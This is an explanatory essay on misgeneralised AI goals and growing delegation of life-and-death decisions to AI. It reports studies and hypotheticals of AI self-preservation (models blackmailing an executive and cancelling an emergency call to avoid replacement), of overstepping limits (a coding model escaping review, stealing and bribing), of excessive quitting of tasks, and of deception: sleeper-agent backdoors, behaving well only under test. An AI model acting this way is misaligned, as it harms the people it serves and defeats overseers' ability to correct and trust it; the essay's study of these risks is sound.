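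A queue like this grows quickly. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute, and the cars normally send 10 a minute. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait an hour for an answer.

The outage hit mobile networks too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire. Some of the stalled cars were blocking each other, according to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as a separate problem. The advantage of shared software is that the whole fleet can be improved together, and Waymo announced such an update within days, according to Bloomberg's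 *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

The cars acted cautiously in unfamiliar conditions, as many researchers want AI systems to do. Nothing suggests that the cars had a wrong goal.

### Can a system notice that it should ask?

One reply to the five-premise argument is that a system could detect unfamiliar conditions and hand over to a person before doing any damage. Shah and colleagues discuss a proposal to keep many learned functions that all fit the training data, and to defer to people whenever the functions disagree. A dispatch program that kept both "sickest first" and "shortest drive first" would hand over to a person the first time the sickest caller was not the closest. But with enough functions, at least one will disagree in almost every case, so a system that requires unanimity will hardly ever act alone.

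*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines mathematically whether asking can work at all. Most theories of learning assume that no single mistake does too much harm, so a system can try everything and keep what works. The paper drops that assumption. In its model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent must keep the product of all these chances high. Even an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

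The agent may ask a mentor what to do, but the share of decisions on which it asks must fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks this rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others. The agent therefore never learns about most sections and has to guess there.

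Two further assumptions make it work. The mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Under the second assumption, called local generalisation, using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but it asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. With enough time, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and its rate of asking both go to zero.

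*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their job well in a world where actions have permanent effects. In one example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent needs outside help to know which is which before choosing.

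The guarantee is far from practical use, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constant and other factors, a million decisions would require about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. The agent in the proof starts with no knowledge, so some initial training data could greatly reduce these numbers. The harder problem is that the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions, and no such detector exists.

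### Asking for help in CoinRun

An experiment on the agent that ran past the coin shows how far real detectors fall short. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move. The expert was a second agent trained with coins in random places. The researchers used 1,000 levels to test several rules for when the agent should ask.

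Some rules made the agent ask when its choice of action was uncertain. This worked better than never asking, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after passing the coin. Rules that used an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual a picture is compared with those from training, did better. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the anomaly detectors and clearly better than the rules based on uncertainty, probably because some of the random questions came early in the level.

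To find out what a good rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The program given the game's image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal state asked less often with a coin present (6.1 per cent) than without one (13.4 per cent), and mostly near ledges. Trinh's team concludes that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all.

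This is evidence against the idea that a system can catch its own wrong goal. Training never required the agent to track the coin separately from the end of the level, so it learned the wrong goal and had no internal sign that anything was wrong. A triage model that had learned to ignore oxygen levels in calm patients might likewise rank those patients last with complete confidence. A separate detector that checks the raw readings has a better chance of catching the error. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a set of tests for deciding when to ask an expert for help. Agents in these tests get no practice with the expert before they face new conditions.

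### Telling language models to quit

Unlike game agents, language models can follow an instruction to be careful. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. The instructions left out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a house. In one round of tests, every model received a prompt telling it to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information.

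On a scale from 0 to 3, this prompt raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Simply telling models they could quit raised safety by 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". The effect varied widely among models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while the smallest Llama model never quit. GPT-5 quit only 12 per cent and was almost as safe as Claude, because it had been safer to begin with.

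That is a good result for adding a sentence or two to a prompt. However, another language model simulated the tasks and graded the results, and the tasks were designed to go wrong, so the rates are unlikely to be the same in ordinary use. The test also concerned unclear instructions, where a careful reader can tell that something is missing, but a model with a misgeneralised goal may not detect any gap.

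How safe it is to quit also depends on the situation left behind. A bank transfer can usually wait until morning, but a triage model that handed back 72 per cent of its patients during an epidemic would leave the hospital with little more than its old system and too few staff to run it. A drone with no radio link cannot ask anyone for instructions, and a car that detects a child one second before impact has no time to ask.

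Finally, the model's consulting a doctor helps only if the doctor knows the answer. If the illness is new to medicine, the doctor may also send the calm patient to the back of the queue. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI at all where no such mentor exists.

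## Whether a system without a dangerous role could become dangerous

While Rivertown's ambulance program ran on a spare computer, its wrong goal could not hurt anyone, because the town had given it no authority. Some researchers doubt this protection would hold for a much more capable system, which they argue could acquire authority nobody meant to give it. If so, a wrong goal could cause serious harm even in a system with a harmless job.

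### A coding assistant that pursues clicks

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a language model to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A human programmer accepts a change by clicking "merge". During training, programmers compare two of the model's pull requests at a time and choose the one that better implements the feature they asked for. The company rewards the model based on these choices and gives it internet access so it can look things up.

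Two goals fit these rewards: writing changes that do what people asked, and getting people to click "merge". They lead to the same behaviour as long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. In the story, the model has learned to pursue clicks.

1. The model writes excellent code, so people use it more and more widely.
2. By reading the internet, it learns that it is a neural network, and that the researchers who monitor it will shut it down if it does something catastrophic.
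3. When it is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into other computers and runs copies of itself there.
4. The copies steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click "merge" on changes whose content no longer matters.
5. Anyone who tries to stop them finds their bank accounts emptied.

Nobody in the story gives the model authority over money or people. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible", but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. That is a modest claim, since people can have good reason to think something unlikely without being able to rule it out.

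Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, adapted the story for a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). In this version, human reviewers miss subtle faults in the code, so the model learns to produce changes that people accept, even if the changes don't do what people want. The company comes to trust the model and temporarily lets it run experiments without a person checking every change. The most effective way for the model to get its changes accepted is then to plant a weakness that lets it skip review permanently.

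Under the four-cause test, the goal in Dragan's version is misspecified, because the reviewers rewarded faulty code, while the goal in the original story is misgeneralised. The danger is much the same in both. Dragan's version seems more realistic, partly because the model starts with a little authority, which the company had an ordinary reason to grant.

### What the argument assumes besides a wrong goal

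Most systems with wrong goals could not do any of this. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had no way to resist its researchers, since nothing in its game represented them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Ngo and colleagues set out what a dangerous system would need:

- It plans, which means that it uses a model of the world to predict where its actions would lead and picks the ones that serve its goal. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but not a thermostat.
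- It can use facts about its own situation. For example, it could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could. AlphaGo can't do this, because its model of the world ends at the edge of the board.
- Its goal is broad, so it covers long periods, large scales or situations unlike those in training.
- It is very capable. Carlsmith has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

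It also needs access to something through which it can gain power, such as the internet, money or people who trust it.

Early evidence suggested that language models know facts about their own situation. Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 difficult questions about topics such as its architecture and training, and it answered 85 per cent correctly. It could also tell which news articles were too recent to have been in its first stage of training. However, a model that can state such facts when asked does not necessarily use them to choose its actions.

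The evidence about broad goals is more indirect. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues infer that it had learned a general representation of obedience, and that more advanced models might extend a goal to much longer tasks than those in their training. The goal that carried over in this example was the one OpenAI intended.

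A system with a broader goal can gain much more from escaping control. Suppose a coding assistant gets 50 changes accepted a week and will run for ten weeks, so honest work would get 500 accepted. A plan to escape review would get 5,000 accepted if it succeeded, and none if people caught the assistant and shut it down. If the assistant's goal covers all ten weeks, the plan is better than honest work whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the goal covers only the current change, the plan gains the assistant nothing. Monitoring that catches more than 90 per cent of attempts would make honest work the better choice in either case.

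### Why power helps with almost any goal

In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals, are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch one cup of coffee would benefit from staying switched on for only a few minutes, but a robot with a broad goal would benefit from staying on for much longer.

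The thesis has some mathematical support. Turner and colleagues, whose work Ngo and colleagues summarise, define the power of a position as its average value across a wide range of possible rewards. They prove that in many environments, the best behaviour for a randomly chosen reward tends to lead to positions with high power. Suppose one road leads to a single village and another leads to ten. If a traveller is equally likely to want any of the eleven villages, the second road is right ten times out of eleven. But real training does not pick rewards at random, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. Later work extends the result to some imperfect agents.

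Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place so the seekers could not use them. This is a simple example of agents acquiring resources without being directly rewarded for it. But the designers had not tried to discourage this, and the agents may have done little real planning.

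Developers would normally penalise a system that grabbed power during training. Shah and colleagues point out that this may not help if the system knows that people will shut it down for behaving badly. Suppose training rewards action A, but a system plans towards a goal that favours action B. Ngo and colleagues explain what happens next:

1. If the system looks only one step ahead, it does B and scores badly, and training changes it until it does A.
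2. If it looks further ahead, it does A throughout training, because good scores protect its goal from change and make people more likely to deploy it.
3. Once training is over, it can do B.

The far-sighted system and one with the intended goal would get the same training score. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the date in the prompt, and the bad behaviour often remained after safety training in the largest models. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces it, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

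Ngo and colleagues sketch two ways AI systems might then gain control. The systems might design new weapons, gain access to factories that could make them, and use the weapons for extortion or attack. Or the systems might serve as trusted personal assistants and take over more and more decisions until they effectively run large companies. Many researchers worry more about the second, gradual route, in which people hand over much of the authority themselves. There is then no clear boundary between authority that a system acquires and authority that people grant.

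### Accidents and optimised harm

Dragan distinguishes accidents from what she calls optimised misalignment. In an accident, people give an AI system power over something important and it causes harm without aiming to, as with the triage model that ranked patients by distress. In optimised misalignment, the system works out how to achieve a wrong goal under new conditions, and its plan may include getting past people.

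Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs a power grid and, because of a wrong goal, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may die, but engineers can stop the harm by taking the system off the grid. The danger would be different in kind if the system also broke into other computers to get more processing power, or resisted the engineers. Carlsmith compares the first case to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

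Christiano's argument that retraining limits the harm would not cover a system that resisted its engineers, because the delay before correction could last indefinitely.

One common objection is that a model clever enough to outwit a company would be clever enough to know that nobody wants it to. Dragan agrees that it would probably know, but she worries that developers cannot yet turn this knowledge into the goal the model pursues. When she asked a model whether it should make people merely believe they were happy, it answered no if it also had to explain its answer, and yes if it didn't.

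She adds that a model that really thought people wanted endless code changes would have no reason to hide what it was doing, so people would have many chances to correct it. Hiding becomes useful when a model knows that people would object. If she is right, a wrong goal may be harder to find in a model that understands people better.

The other objection is that models will not pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. Dragan accepts that the risk is small if this stays true, and considers it one of the main points the argument depends on. But she thinks it would be hard to prove that models will never learn to plan well in new situations. A model that predicts human text may have to learn something about how people plan, and later training might then only have to direct that ability toward a goal.

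### How likely Carlsmith thinks it is

Carlsmith divides the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable systems that plan and understand their situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
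4. Some deployed systems do seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 he put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He describes his estimate as subjective and highly unstable. He gave the first premise about 65 per cent. If each of the other five had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the total would be 2 per cent. At 60 per cent each the total would be 5 per cent, and at 70 per cent each, 11 per cent. Few people could confidently choose between 50, 60 and 70 per cent for a premise about 2070.

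He also discusses several reasons for doubt. Many valuable tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning or knowledge of one's situation. Perhaps companies will automate most work without building the systems the argument is about.

Most people have goals but few try to take over anything, which Carlsmith attributes partly to their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company. Humans also have ethical limits and rivals of roughly equal power, and a very capable AI system might have neither.

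The hardest objection to answer seems to be that training might produce systems that never consider seeking power. The grid system could plan cleverly to favour town A while ignoring every plan that involves breaking into other computers. Carlsmith says this would be very good news, but he suspects it would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it could recognise. Ngo and colleagues add that penalising visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power discreetly. Neither argument settles what training does in practice, and both papers warn that their concepts are still informal and could mislead.

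### Anthropic's simulated companies

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. According to *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), an article by the law professor Peter Salib in the online magazine Lawfare, the researchers told each model it was an email agent for a company, and gave it the company's emails and tools for sending messages and running commands. The company and everything in it were invented. Some prompts also gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

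In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down and replace it. Some versions included emails in which colleagues tried and failed to change his mind. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In another scenario, the model faced no threat. Its company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked it for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be punished or replaced for refusing.

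In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call to the emergency services went through the model, which could cancel it. According to Salib, the models that let Kyle die did so by cancelling the call, not merely by failing to help.

| What the model did | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed Kyle (five leading models) | 79% | 96% (Claude Opus 4) |
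| Leaked the plans | 4% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 100% |
| Cancelled the emergency call | 0% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 94% (DeepSeek-R1) |

On average, the models cancelled the emergency call about 60 per cent of the time. In comparison runs without a threat of replacement, none of them blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in a hundred samples. Something in the scenarios therefore caused the behaviour.

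The blackmail result bears more directly on the power-seeking argument, because a model that blackmails an executive is trying to gain influence that nobody gave it. In the emergency-call test, the model already controlled the calls, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong in a delegated role. It would be a strong reason not to let any of these models screen emergency calls, whatever one thinks about AI systems seeking power.

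### Contrived tests and what they measure

The programmer Simon Willison calls the server-room scenario "particularly contrived". Salib agrees that the results don't mean that 96 per cent of AI office assistants would blackmail their managers. The researchers deliberately left the models few options, and without the emails about colleagues' failed attempts, many models would probably have tried persuasion first.

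Salib also claims that similar situations arise frequently in the real world, because companies often replace their models. Companies do replace models often, but it is uncommon for a model to have just read a secret about the person replacing it. If one in a million assistants ever faced such a choice, ten million assistants would produce about ten blackmail attempts, even with a blackmail rate of 96 per cent. The tests measure how models behave in this situation, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

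Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, make a broader criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of wrong goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes, and they suggest ways to make the field more rigorous.

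Anthropic's tests avoid the worst of these faults because they cover many models and include comparison runs. They are more vulnerable to the complaint about theory. A model might blackmail Kyle because it consistently acts to stay in operation, because it is pursuing the goal in its prompt too zealously, or because it has learned from fiction how stories about threatened machines usually go. These explanations lead to different predictions about how models would behave in real offices.

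Salib reports high rates of harmful behaviour even when the prompt contained no explicit goal and the model's replacement shared all its goals, so excessive loyalty to an assigned goal cannot fully explain the behaviour. In one such run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it could not verify Kyle's claim about the replacement and that "self-preservation is critical". But as Salib acknowledges, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Imitation of fiction also remains a possible explanation, because a machine facing shutdown is a familiar plot whether or not the prompt states a goal.

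Critics objected that earlier experiments instructed models to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic used gentler prompts and never told the models how to rank their goal against other concerns. This answers part of the objection, although a scenario can push a model towards an action without explicit instructions.

Models may also recognise a test. When the researchers asked models to consider whether they were in one, the models did less harm in the runs where they suspected that the scenario was fake. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real use than in tests. That is possible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because even the scenarios that models said were real were fictional, and asking the question may itself change what a model does. Recognition is still a serious problem for anyone who wants reassurance from a test, since a model may behave well only because it has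 detected the test.

### Dung's inference from present to future

Dung tries to put the worry about future systems on firmer ground by starting with existing ones. He calls a system misaligned if it pursues goals that its designers don't want. His inference has four steps:

1. Some present systems are misaligned, and their bad behaviour is not just a lack of skill.
2. Misalignment is hard to predict and to remedy, sometimes hard to detect, and the usual result of training unless people work to prevent it.
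3. In more capable systems, it will be harder to detect and prevent.
4. A system that rivals or exceeds people in many important fields might also resist correction, and people might be unable to overrule it.

He concludes that if such systems arrive within decades, aligning them could be very difficult, and that the possible damage is large enough to take seriously despite the uncertainty.

One of Dung's two examples supports the first step well. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a place where it could circle endlessly, hitting targets and crashing into another boat. This earned more points than racing as intended could have, so the agent clearly did not lack skill. The other example, the early ChatGPT, is less clear. Dung argues that better prompts often improve a model's answers, so the model must already have had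 the ability. But ChatGPT's claim that 47 is larger than 64 looks more like an ordinary mistake, and Dung admits that alignment and capability can't always be separated.

He acknowledges that the second step generalises from only these two kinds of system. The boat's behaviour surprised its designers, but anyone watching could see that something was wrong. Researchers are also more likely to write about failures that surprised them, so well-known cases may make misalignment look less predictable than it usually is.

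The evidence on the third step is mixed. Dung himself gives two reasons for optimism. Misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so companies have less reason to deploy them, and a more capable model may generalise better from human feedback. The first reason fails, though, if a system hides its goal well enough to seem useful. People will also struggle to check scientific work beyond their own ability, and a cleverer system can find more loopholes in its reward. In the study where the right answer was always option A, larger Qwen models mostly kept doing the maths. But Perez and colleagues (2022), cited by Ngo and colleagues, found that larger language models expressed more desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals.

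The fourth step does not follow from the present cases, since neither the boat agent nor ChatGPT resisted correction. Dung bases it on the instrumental convergence thesis, which he explicitly does not evaluate, so this part of his case depends on the same assumptions as Carlsmith's. Anthropic's later simulated companies are more relevant evidence for the fourth step than either of his examples, because the models there acted to prevent their own replacement.

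Dung also says he mostly leaves goal misgeneralisation aside. The boat agent had a misspecified goal, which OpenAI could have fixed by rewarding progress in the race. A better reward would not have fixed the CoinRun agent, because it was already being rewarded for the right thing.

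## Whether more life-and-death decisions will be handed to AI

A wrong goal can do more harm in a system that has authority, so the danger depends partly on how much authority people will give to AI. They can hand it over formally, by changing a rule so that a machine may act without approval. They can also hand it over gradually, when the rule stays the same but the people who approve each action have less time or knowledge to check it.

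### Pressure to delegate in war

Jamming encourages militaries to formally delegate decisions to AI. Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot.

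The demand for speed encourages militaries to hand decisions to AI gradually. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian cited investigative reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If a person spent 20 minutes on each, the military would need about 333 reviewers working without a break. At 20 seconds each, it would need six. A military that wants this pace without hiring hundreds of reviewers has to shorten the reviews, even if a person still approves every strike.

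Governments also worry that their rivals will be first to remove humans from targeting decisions. In June 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor reports that one official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes, and a senior American special operations officer urged caution in the same debate.

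Countries have given up limits on weapons before because they feared a rival. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

The argument that rivalry will push armies to hand these decisions to AI is only as strong as the advantage an army gains by removing the person. With last-mile guidance, drones already get through much of the jamming while a pilot still picks the target. Ukrainian manufacturers have more reason than most to remove people, yet they expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators while humans still decide on strikes, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

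### Staff shortages in medicine

The World Health Organization expects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Software can examine one more scan for very little money, while training another radiologist takes more than a decade.

The case for delegation is strongest where the alternative is no care at all. Suppose a specialist finds 90 of 100 cancers and a program finds 80. Replacing the specialist with the program would leave ten more patients undiagnosed. In a district where nobody reads the scans, the same program would find 80 cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed.

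In richer countries, the pressure to use AI comes from cost and waiting lists. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. A hospital manager could reasonably ask next whether anyone needs to read the scans that the software scores as lowest-risk. The trial didn't test this, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

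### How people could lose influence without deciding to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its own institutions even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
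2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Competition punishes any company or state that holds back.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and votes and consumer choices have less effect.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in another, for instance when companies that have automated their work use their wealth to influence the law.

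They think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no system has a wrong goal and each does exactly what its owner asked.

There is little direct evidence yet on how strong the mechanism described in this argument is. The argument depends heavily on step 2, because people keep their bargaining power if AI can replace them in only some roles. Step 4 is also open to doubt, since pensioners have kept a good deal of political influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else. A much smaller version of the argument is enough for a hospital or an army. Each staff cut makes sense on its own, but after enough cuts nobody is left who could do the work without the software.

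### The case that delegation will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but organisations adopt new tools only as fast as people can change rules, habits and training.

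Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill, because regulators demand evidence and complex models are hard to test for every condition of use. One of their examples is a program from the company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital.

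They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. However capable a system becomes, people decide what it can access. They can approve each of its actions, but they can also audit it, restrict its access, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. Companies have a financial reason to do this, because a badly controlled product is expensive. Uber left the driverless-car business after the death in Tempe, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, while Waymo, which was more careful, grew.

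Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, which would give people a chance to discover a bad goal early.

### How those claims have held up

Driverless cars fit the prediction well. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. Seventeen years later, Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars on the road, among close to 300 million other American vehicles. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after they kept driving into construction zones.

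Medical regulators have been cautious too, as the conditions on the skin-cancer program DERM in England and on Utah's prescription pilot show. But Epic's sepsis program is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because hundreds of hospitals were already using it when the independent results came out in 2021. The program was decision support, which often gets less scrutiny than a device that acts alone.

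Chatbots reached people in danger even faster. More than a million people a week were showing signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT, which no regulator had to approve as a crisis counsellor. So adoption may be slow for products sold for safety-critical work, but people can start using general-purpose products for the same work without that approval.

A good record in minor roles also protects less against a misgeneralised goal than against most other faults, because a trial period, like Rivertown's training calls, may not include the conditions that would reveal the goal.

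Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, but the checks they rely on are weakest in war. Armies buy in secret, the families of people killed abroad can rarely sue, and more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by 2026. Even so, Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that strike targets independently have appeared only in select instances. Experts quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* said there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian findings in Zaporizhzhia.

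### Europe's postponed duties

Regulation can slow the adoption of AI only once its rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes some systems as high-risk, including those that dispatch ambulances or rank emergency patients. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them.

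These duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. If Hilltown were in the EU, it could therefore install its dispatch program more than a year before the Act required anyone to be able to overrule it, although other laws on safety and data would still apply. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

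### What negotiators removed in September

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts finished a draft of possible rules on 5 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours in a closed session changing it, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. They removed three requirements:

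- Autonomous weapons should work predictably and reliably.
- Users should take ethical considerations into account.
- A person should check certain targets that AI had identified before a strike.

The deleted check would have addressed systems like Lavender and Maven more directly than anything else in the draft. But the final text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

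The draft had "human judgment and control", but the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, got it changed to "control and human judgment". A Korean peace campaigner who attended describes the argument in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. Egypt objected that with control first, a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland and Norway then secured a provision that addresses much of this concern. However a state exercises control, people must judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, for example by limiting the area and time in which a drone may search.

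Another dispute was over whether a person must choose individual targets or may choose a category. The Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final version has "the specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that a profile such as "people in uniform carrying weapons" could then count as a specific group. A machine that picked individuals by that profile would fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The campaigner gives the example of a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool, who might match such a profile.

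### The Geneva conference in November

The treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) gives their positions before the talks. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the wording that Russia refused.

| Who | What they wanted | Main argument |
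|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to five years of talks on non-binding guidelines | Existing law is enough |
| Russia | No commitment to "negotiate" or to "prohibitions and restrictions" | Existing law is enough |
| Most parties | Negotiations on a binding agreement, in one or two years | The weapons raise new problems |
| Red Cross | A ban on unpredictable weapons and on those aimed at people, and limits on the rest | Existing law doesn't deal well enough with the specific risks |

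Support for new rules was broad, though the counts measure different things. In September, 76 states backed negotiations on a binding agreement, 70 of them parties to the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The Red Cross cites 163 states that voted at the United Nations in October for negotiating "an instrument", a term that leaves open whether it would be binding.

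Reports differ on the European position. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Bot Mutiny's summary of The Guardian's reporting lists both, along with Britain, among the countries that resisted binding rules. A campaigner told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that all three countries proposed leaving the legal status open, which might explain the conflicting accounts.

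The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. By Løvold's account, the majority gradually gave way on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said Russia was deliberately stalling, while the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

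The conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law still covers autonomous weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The law does not specify how a person should meet these requirements when the weapon chooses the target, place and moment.

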